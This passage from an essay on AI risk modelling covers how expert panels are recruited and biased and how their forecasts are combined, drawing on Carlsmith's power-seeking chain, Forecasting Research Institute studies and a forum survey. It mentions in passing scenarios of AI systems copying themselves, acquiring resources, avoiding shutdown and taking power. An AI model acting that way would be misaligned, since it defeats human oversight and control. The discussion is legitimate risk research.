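The LEAP team asked about votes because it pays prizes for accuracy and needs questions with a definite answer. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast, but anyone can count votes. titotal accepted this and suggested asking two questions, one for the panellist's own probability and one that the team can score.

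The institute corrected the wording in the paper. Ezra Karger, a co-author, argued that the mistake had little effect on the main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal largely agreed, since this was one question out of 18, but pointed out that it was among the few about AI progress as a whole and the one others were most likely to quote. Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which left anyone who expected less with no better option than "slow".

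Good Judgment raised a similar issue over a later wave in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), objecting that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI forecasters, while the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business depends on superforecasters. Still, a modeller who borrows a number from any large panel should copy it from the full question, not the summary.

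### Reserving seats for opposing views

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, choosing them because they disagreed. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, talked, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

Neither group changed its estimate much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the most useful questions they found was whether, before 2030, an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage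 point.

The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about this century. The organisers attributed it partly to differences in general outlook, such as how quickly the world tends to change and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs.

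For a risk modeller, finding the question about self-copying is more useful than knowing the group's average. The organisers invited equal numbers from each side, 11 people near 20% and 11 near 0.12%, so the average is about 10%. With 16 worried participants and six sceptics, it would have been nearly 15%. When a modeller reserves seats by opinion, the number given to each side largely determines the average, so the two sides' estimates should be kept separate.

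The organisers also had to choose who would represent each side. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism community referred the worried participants. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The project therefore compared one part of the AI safety community with a group of mostly generalists. The result might have been different if the sceptics had been machine-learning researchers who knew the arguments and rejected them. A modeller can improve on this by asking sceptics to nominate the sceptical participants.

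### Specialists in the harm

Another way to widen a panel is to ask people who know the harm but may know little about AI. For a study of biological risk from language models, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters.

The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If an AI system could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments, the estimate rose to 1.5%. With stronger protections on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to about 0.4%.

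Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. Tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by spring 2025. The specialists were badly wrong about when such help would arrive, though they may well have been right about what it would do for an attacker, since that question is about viruses and laboratories.

Economists can contribute in the same limited way. The 2026 study *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public, and its appendix describes how each group was recruited. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run official and private forecasts.

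The researchers also asked everyone to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at many mental and physical tasks. In that case, the experts expected growth of about 4% a year and expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or ten million jobs, to AI. LEAP's experts made similar forecasts in summer 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid.

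If the question states what to assume about AI, the panel can include people who don't follow the field. A labour economist who doesn't know whether rapid progress is likely can still judge what it would do to employment, and a virologist can judge what a capable assistant would do in a laboratory. But the description of the AI system has to be detailed enough for an outsider to picture, and whoever writes it can influence the answers.

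### More countries and government nominees

A model of worldwide losses from hospital attacks needs an estimate of how often a hospital in Lagos can restore its data, and a panel from London and San Francisco may not know. Two-thirds of LEAP's early respondents lived in North America, and the 2025 Delphi study reported only two panellists from Africa.

Governments can fill such gaps by nominating panel members. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

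Government nomination settles who has the right to choose the experts, which matters if governments are supposed to act on the result. But it also lets each government choose someone who supports its policies, and nominees may hesitate to publicly contradict the officials who chose them. The nominees' views are not a sample of expert opinion, because each nominee was chosen through a different and usually unpublished process.

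In Bengio and colleagues' report, the panel of government nominees gave only technical feedback. Nominees could point out an error or an omission but could not outvote the writers, who had full discretion over the content. Yoshua Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility. A modeller could likewise ask government nominees to review the definitions and causal links, where one good objection is enough to justify a change, and leave the probability estimates to others.

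The report also had senior advisers with very different opinions. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have both warned that AI could cause human extinction. Thomas Dietterich is the researcher who refused to answer Grace's survey, and Arvind Narayanan has argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. But even an international exercise draws on a small pool of people. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper, the SaferAI risk modeller Malcolm Murray led one of the report's chapters, and some of the report's forecasts came from research by the Forecasting Research Institute. A modeller who treated the report and LEAP as two independent sources would count part of the evidence twice.

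### Language models as simulated experts

If specialists are too few or too expensive, a modeller can ask a language model to answer as a hospital security engineer, a virologist or a criminologist would. SaferAI did this for eight of its nine models of cyberattacks. A simulated panel can answer thousands of questions overnight and do so again whenever a new AI system comes out, which would be impractical for a human panel.

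AI systems have become good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on a more recent contest in which humans and bots competed live. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

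Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question below the professionals. As with human panels, a few good forecasters did better than a crowd that included many weak ones.

A risk model needs forecasters who do well on conditional questions as well as ordinary ones, because almost every parameter in it is conditional. An example is the chance that intruders spread unnoticed given that they have got in. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he consulted thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. Alexander also writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve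 a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

Some of the bots' success may also come from having a good answer to copy. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and shows forecasters the market's current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that, among forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price they were shown and none clearly did better. There is no heavily traded market on the probability that a misaligned AI system takes over, so the closest thing a language model has to a price is the set of estimates people have already published.

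Those estimates come disproportionately from worried people, since sceptics who lost interest in the argument early wrote little for a language model to learn from. When a modeller asks the language model to answer as a sceptical engineer, it may therefore reproduce what AI safety writers think such a person would say. The bias could also go the other way, since training models to sound measured may pull every simulated expert towards a moderate figure.

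Giving one model 200 job titles does not produce 200 independent opinions. If the simulated experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for dependence makes the 200 equivalent to about 1.25 independent experts. Using models from several companies would help only to the extent that the models were trained on different text.

A modeller can test a simulated panel before relying on it. For example, the modeller could ask ten real hospital engineers to estimate a few parameters and withhold their answers from the language model. If the simulated engineers' answers match both the average and the spread of the real ones, the simulated panel may be good enough for similar parameters. If they match the average but are all nearly the same, the modeller should not use their agreement as a measure of uncertainty.

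Presenting the AI forecasts separately is safer. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, does this in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets forecasts from three AI companies beside those of human experts for the six events on which it has both. Readers can see where the two disagree, and the AI forecasts cannot outweigh the human ones by outnumbering them.

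### Matching each group to what it knows

The main objection to widening the panel is that it dilutes knowledge. Suppose 20 virologists put a parameter at 10%, which is about right, and a modeller adds 80 economists who guess 50%. The average becomes 42%, so the panel is more diverse but much less accurate. Someone who thinks the AI safety community's estimates reflect years of careful study can fairly object on the same grounds to adding machine-learning researchers who have never considered the arguments.

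This happens only if everyone answers every question with equal weight. A better rule is to ask each group for the parameters it can judge. For an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, the division might look like this.

| Parameter | Who should estimate it | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When AI can give expert help in a virus laboratory | AI specialists, and forecasters with a good record on AI | Both have underestimated progress |
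| How many people would try to start an epidemic | Specialists in terrorism and crime | They may expect future attackers to resemble past ones |
| Whether the help would get a novice through the work | Virologists, using trials where possible | Many have not used the latest systems |
| How far the disease would spread | Epidemiologists | They have little experience of engineered viruses |
| Whether governments would act in time | Policy specialists from several countries | They may overrate the institutions they know |

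The biological study shows how much this can matter. Suppose the virologists had supplied every number and had given AI only a 10% chance of reaching the critical level within the year. Their estimate of that year's risk would have been

$$0.1 \times 1.5\% + 0.9 \times 0.3\% = 0.42\%$$

If AI specialists who knew that the capability already existed had supplied the first number, the estimate would have been 1.5%, more than three times as high, even if the virologists' beliefs about viruses had stayed the same.

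Dividing the work also makes recruitment easier, because the modeller no longer has to find the rare experts in both AI and a particular harm whom Jackson and colleagues describe. If the modeller describes the AI system in the question, a virologist with no interest in AI can serve on the panel, which removes one source of self-selection.

The drawback of dividing the chain among specialists is that nobody may be looking at all of it. The AI specialists and the virologists have to mean the same thing by "expert help", or their estimates can't be combined. The safest way to define it is with a test that both groups have seen. The steps may also be linked, for instance because fast AI progress would leave governments less time to act. A few panellists should therefore estimate the full chain as a check. Generalist forecasters are well suited to this because they are used to asking how often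 similar things have happened, and they may notice when plausible estimates for each step produce an implausible overall result.

For some parameters, no group has the right knowledge. Virologists have seen outbreaks and incident responders have seen intrusions, but no one has seen an AI system try to take power or knows how often humanity would recover. AI safety researchers have thought longest about these parameters, machine-learning researchers know the systems, and superforecasters have the best record on other rare events. None of these advantages justifies using only one group's estimates, so the modeller should run the model once with each group's estimates for these parameters and publish all the results.

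## Putting the answers into the model and testing the panel's effect

Modelers can use a panel's estimates as single values, as distributions, or as the basis for alternative versions of the risk model. The choice affects how much a one-sided panel distorts the result and how easily a reader can detect the distortion.

### Single values, distributions and rival structures

The simplest method is to give each parameter one number. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for his own six-step argument. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was

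$$65\% \times 80\% \times 40\% \times 65\% \times 40\% \times 95\% \approx 5\%$$

Anyone can check this calculation or put in different numbers. But a single value doesn't show how unsure its author is. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

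Modellers who want to keep that uncertainty usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each parameter from a distribution, runs the model with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. To get the distributions, Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's best guess, range and stated confidence. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For quantities they use a related curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean depends on its lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*:

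$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose an expert estimates that hospitals face between 500 and 3,000 attempted attacks a year, with 1,000 the most likely number. The curve for that estimate has a mean of 1,250, so a modeller who entered only 1,000 would understate the expected losses by a fifth.

A simulation can only include the uncertainty that the experts expressed. If every panellist's estimate is too high, ten thousand draws will produce a smooth curve that is also too high. Murray and colleagues add that their curves describe uncertainty about averages, not the full variation in how bad an attack can be. Their method therefore probably understates the risk from rare, enormous losses, which they recommend modelling separately.

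Some experts can't say whether a probability is 2% or 4% but can say that it lies between 1% and 10%. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that uses such broad bands and records the assumptions behind them. Bands reflect what the experts know more accurately, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If four steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the total probability could be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

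None of these methods helps when experts reject the steps themselves, as some of Carlsmith's reviewers did. The modeller then needs a second model with a different structure. Carlsmith wrote a three-step version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. However, he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions, so the match is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter. A better test would be to randomly split a panel in half, give each half a different version, and compare the totals.

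### How a shared bias multiplies

Suppose the true probability of each of six steps is 60%, given the steps before it. The chance of catastrophe is then

$$0.6^6 \approx 4.7\%$$

If a worried panel overstates every step by a fifth, it will answer 72% each time, and the model will give

$$0.72^6 \approx 13.9\%$$

The result is nearly three times the true figure, although no single answer looks unreasonable. A panel that understated every step by a fifth would answer 48% for each and get 1.2%, about a quarter of the true figure.

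Independent errors distort the total much less. Suppose a separate coin toss for each of the six steps decides whether the answer is a fifth too high or a fifth too low. The total will reach 13.9% only if all six answers are too high, which happens one time in 64. Nearly four times in five, the total will be between 2.8% and 6.2%.

In most exercises, one panel estimates every step, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. Murray and colleagues kept the same experts for a whole model because estimating one parameter helped them with the others. Keeping the same experts also makes it more likely that they all have the same scenario in mind. But if they are generally pessimistic about AI, their pessimism affects every estimate that gets multiplied together. Assigning steps to different specialists helps only if those specialists don't share a bias.

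Small changes to several steps can together double the overall risk estimate. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not give new figures for the steps, but raising each of the first five by about 15% would have been enough. The two at 40% would become 46%, the two at 65% would become 75%, and the one at 80% would become 92%. Few readers would object to any one of these changes.

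He also wrote that the people he talked to most about these issues were "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that the same was true of him. He tried to adjust his probabilities for this, though only roughly. That is sensible for someone forming an opinion, but a modeller who later reweights the answers to correct for selection may be correcting for it a second time. A questionnaire should ask panellists whether they have already adjusted their estimates for selection, and by how much.

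### Why a long chain can understate the risk

Splitting a risk into steps can also make it look too small. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Giving Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one put his overall chance at about 2%. But the hurdles were related. A candidate who had cleared the first three would probably have the support needed to clear the rest, so the later probabilities should have been much higher than 50%.

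The same can happen with AI risk. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps has a 90% probability, and an even chance that it is easy to control, in which case each has a 30% probability. Taken alone, every step has a probability of 60%, and multiplying those figures gives 4.7%. The correct answer is

$$\frac{0.9^6 + 0.3^6}{2} \approx 26.6\%$$

The first calculation is wrong because each step that occurs is evidence that AI is hard to control. An expert who took this into account would answer 60% for the first step, 75% for the second, 84% for the third and close to 90% by the last. Answering 60% for every step would understate the risk almost sixfold.

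Carlsmith warned that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. He also suspected that people dislike giving very high probabilities, so each added step tends to lower the total whether or not it adds a real obstacle. He did not think this was a reason to avoid splitting an estimate into steps, since a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong.

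Quantities can also be linked. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not connect the number of attackers with their chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. Suppose criminals are equally likely to make 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate or 3,000 attempts with a 3% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 40 successful attacks, but the true average is 50.

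A chain also counts only the routes that its author included. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound partly for this reason. His second step requires strong incentives to build dangerous systems, for example, but someone might build one out of scientific curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

If a model includes several independent routes to the same harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all of them fail. Adding two further routes with a 3% chance each to the 4.7% chain gives

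$$1 - (0.953 \times 0.97 \times 0.97) \approx 10.3\%$$

Modellers can also include a "leak" term, which allows for routes that nobody has described. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues point out that traditional risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail in advance. That assumption is more realistic for a reactor than for an AI system that people use for almost anything.

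More detail is therefore not always better. Murray and colleagues found that smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI systems, but an expert judging a broad step may account for routes that the detailed version omits. They leave a step whole when splitting it would add more error than it removes, for instance when records show how often the step succeeds but not how.

### Forty-two people and six estimates

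Bates used survey answers as the inputs to a version of Carlsmith's chain in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 under the name Froolow. Bates recruited respondents through that forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

The survey asked respondents to assume that artificial general intelligence had been invented, so it dropped Carlsmith's first step and his 2070 deadline. It added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately direct an AI system to do something catastrophic.

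Bates combined the answers using a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer randomly picks one respondent's answer for each of the six steps, making each pick separately, and multiplies the six answers together. Bates ran this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The headline estimate, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

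Low totals are common because the model multiplies the answers together, so one low answer makes the total low and even an answer of 100% can't raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that funders should try to find out whether we do before planning for a moderate risk.

Forum members questioned both the averaging and the mixing of different people's answers. In reply, Bates worked out what other methods would give.

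| How the survey's answers are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step with the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix different people's answers, then take the mean | 9.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
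| Ask for the overall risk directly, then take the geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |

The first five results all come from the same six questions, so the modeller's choices alone changed the estimate more than tenfold.

Several commenters argued that the mean was right for deciding how to bet or spend money. Bates thought either average was defensible and that the distribution mattered more than any summary of it.

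Mixing different people's answers is harder to defend. People who were pessimistic about one step tended to be somewhat pessimistic about others, and mixing removes that correlation. This lowers the mean from 17.3% to 9.7%. Bates accepted that the method handles correlated answers badly but considered the effect modest compared with uncertainty that spans a factor of ten or more.

If a respondent's answers rise and fall together because AI really is either hard or easy to control, the modeller should keep them together. If the link only reflects each respondent's general mood, mixing answers from different respondents removes some of the noise. The modeller can't tell which is the case from one number per step, so the survey should also have asked for reasons.

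The distribution of totals also doesn't quite mean what Bates took it to mean, because disagreement between respondents is not the same as a set of possible worlds. One person may answer 50% because they think a catastrophe depends on something like a coin toss, and another because they think it is either almost certain or almost impossible. Their answers look the same in the survey, but only the second person thinks research could reveal which kind of world we live in.

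When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%. Multiplying together each respondent's estimates for the six steps, then averaging the results in the same way, gives only 2.3%. Respondents may have been thinking of routes that the six steps left out, or may not have allowed for the earlier steps when answering the later ones. A few people with very low products also pull the 2.3% down. A modeller who finds such a gap should show each panellist both totals and ask which one they believe.

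The headline risk estimate depended heavily on extreme answers. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, and the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates reports that almost every respondent put the risk above 1.6%.

In a second essay, Bates changed the model's structure instead of its numbers, so that either a catastrophe or a solution to the alignment problem could come first. This change lowered the estimated risk by about a third.

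### Reweighting the panel

Post-stratification reweights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. It can correct for one group having been more likely to reply.

Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 experts are concerned about AI and 700 are less concerned, and that 120 of the first group and 70 of the second reply. The concerned respondents average 25% and the less concerned respondents 6%, so the panel's unweighted average is 18%. Weighting the groups by their true shares gives

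$$0.3 \times 25\% + 0.7 \times 6\% = 11.7\%$$

This would be right if the people who replied had the same average as the rest of their group. Suppose that is true of the concerned group, but that the 630 less concerned people who stayed silent would have averaged only about 3.8%. Including them would bring their group's average down to 4%, and the true figure is

$$0.3 \times 25\% + 0.7 \times 4\% = 10.3\%$$

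Reweighting removed most of the error. Some remained because the method assumed that replying was unrelated to opinion within each group, but even among the less concerned, the more worried people were more likely to reply.

The example also assumes that the modeller knows how many of the 1,000 experts are concerned, which is rarely true. Staff pages and conference programmes show where people work and what they study, but not how worried they are. Modellers therefore have to weight by employer, field or country, which corrects the bias only to the extent that opinion varies with those traits. If concerned people were equally common in universities and companies, and replied at the same higher rate in both, weighting by employer would leave the average unchanged.

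Reweighting can also give a few people a lot of influence. In the 2024 survey of safety measures by Uuk and colleagues, industry staff made up about 17% of those invited but only six of the 76 who replied. Weighting by sector to match the invitation list would count each of those six people's answers slightly more than twice, including any that came from misreading a question.

### Late replies, recruiting routes and missing answers

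People who reply only after several reminders may resemble those who never reply. Suppose the average estimate is 22% among people who answered the first email, 17% among those who needed one reminder and 12% among those who needed two. The modeller could reasonably suspect that the average among people who never replied is below the panel's. But the modeller shouldn't simply extend the trend, which would reach 2% after two more reminders and then fall below zero. The modeller should also check whether anything happened between the reminders, since a frightening news story could raise later estimates regardless of who gave them.

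The modeller can test how much each recruiting route affects the result by rerunning the model with one route left out at a time. If the full panel's answers give hospital losses of $40 million a year and leaving out the public form gives $39 million, the form made little difference. If the estimate drops to $22 million, readers need to know. A gap between routes doesn't prove bias. For example, people recruited from hospital security teams may give lower estimates because they know more about backups.

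Another check is to calculate how much the missing answers could change the average. In the example, the 190 people who replied average 18%, and 810 did not reply. If all 810 would have said 0%, the average for the whole population would be 3.4%, and if all would have said 100%, it would be 84.4%. The true average must lie between those limits, but they are too far apart to be very useful. If a modeller assumes that the people who did not reply would average between 2% and 25%, the range narrows to between 5% and 24%.

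Working backwards from the decision is often more useful. Suppose a regulator will act if the average expert puts the risk above 10%. The average for all 1,000 falls below that level only if the 810 silent people average less than about 8.1%, which a follow-up survey can test. In the example, the silent people average about 8.5%, so the overall average is just above 10% and the regulator would be right to act.

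### Separate runs for each camp

If a panel contains two opposed camps, the modeller should also run the model separately with each camp's answers and see whether the decision changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, at the end of a 2023 project, the concerned camp put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that a safeguard would reduce its probability by a hundredth, for example from 20% to 19.8%. The safeguard would be worth $200 billion by the concerned camp's estimate and $1.2 billion by the sceptics'.

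If the safeguard costs $1 billion, both camps should support it, and the makeup of the panel does not affect the decision. If it costs $10 billion, only the concerned camp should support it, because it is worth the money if the risk is above 1%. The modeller then needs to know which side of 1% the risk is on, and the average of the two camps is of little help. Putting a price on extinction is crude, but the same test works with any threshold a regulator might set.

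Separate runs can also show where the camps disagree. In Bates's survey, the self-described experts were more worried than the respondents as a whole.

| Step, given the ones before it | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use the systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
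| Nobody deliberately directs the systems to do something catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The systems gain the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until humanity has lost power for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates attributes almost all of the difference to the fifth step, whether humanity could contain a misaligned system. But putting the experts' answer to that step into the full group's chain raises the total from 18.7% to 24.9%, which closes only a little more than half of the gap. Most of the rest comes from the third step. Containment is still the largest single source of disagreement, so a modeller should ask the two groups to discuss it first.

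Bates thought selection could easily explain why the experts were more worried. But selection alone would not obviously explain why the two groups differed a lot on containment but little on whether alignment is hard. The experts may know something about containment, or they may have read the same few arguments about it. With only 14 experts, the pattern could also be due to chance.

A modeller should decide on these checks before seeing the answers. With enough ways to divide a panel, some subgroup will differ by chance, and a modeller who has seen the answers could easily report only the divisions that make the panel look balanced.

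### What a report should disclose

Readers can repeat these checks only if the report includes enough information. Froolow complains that people who publish estimates of AI risk are often vague about the structure of their models. Reports are often just as vague about the panel. In a small field, publishing individual answers may reveal who gave them, so the modeller should ask for consent and use broad categories such as "university" or "company" instead of employers' names.

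A report should disclose:

- the population that the panel is meant to represent, and the list or rule used to find its members
- how many people the modeller invited, how many replied and how many finished, separately for each recruiting route, including any route where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation
- what the modeller knows about those who did not reply
- panellists' fields, types of employer, relevant funding and earlier views on AI risk, and any overlap with the report's authors or with other panels
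- the exact questions, definitions and briefing materials, and the dates when people answered
- each person's answers, with the answers to different steps kept together, and any that the modeller changed or removed
- the model's structure, the routes it leaves out, the steps it treats as independent, and the rule for combining answers, with a note of when the modeller chose it
- the results with and without weights, for each recruiting route and each camp, and the estimate at which the decision would change
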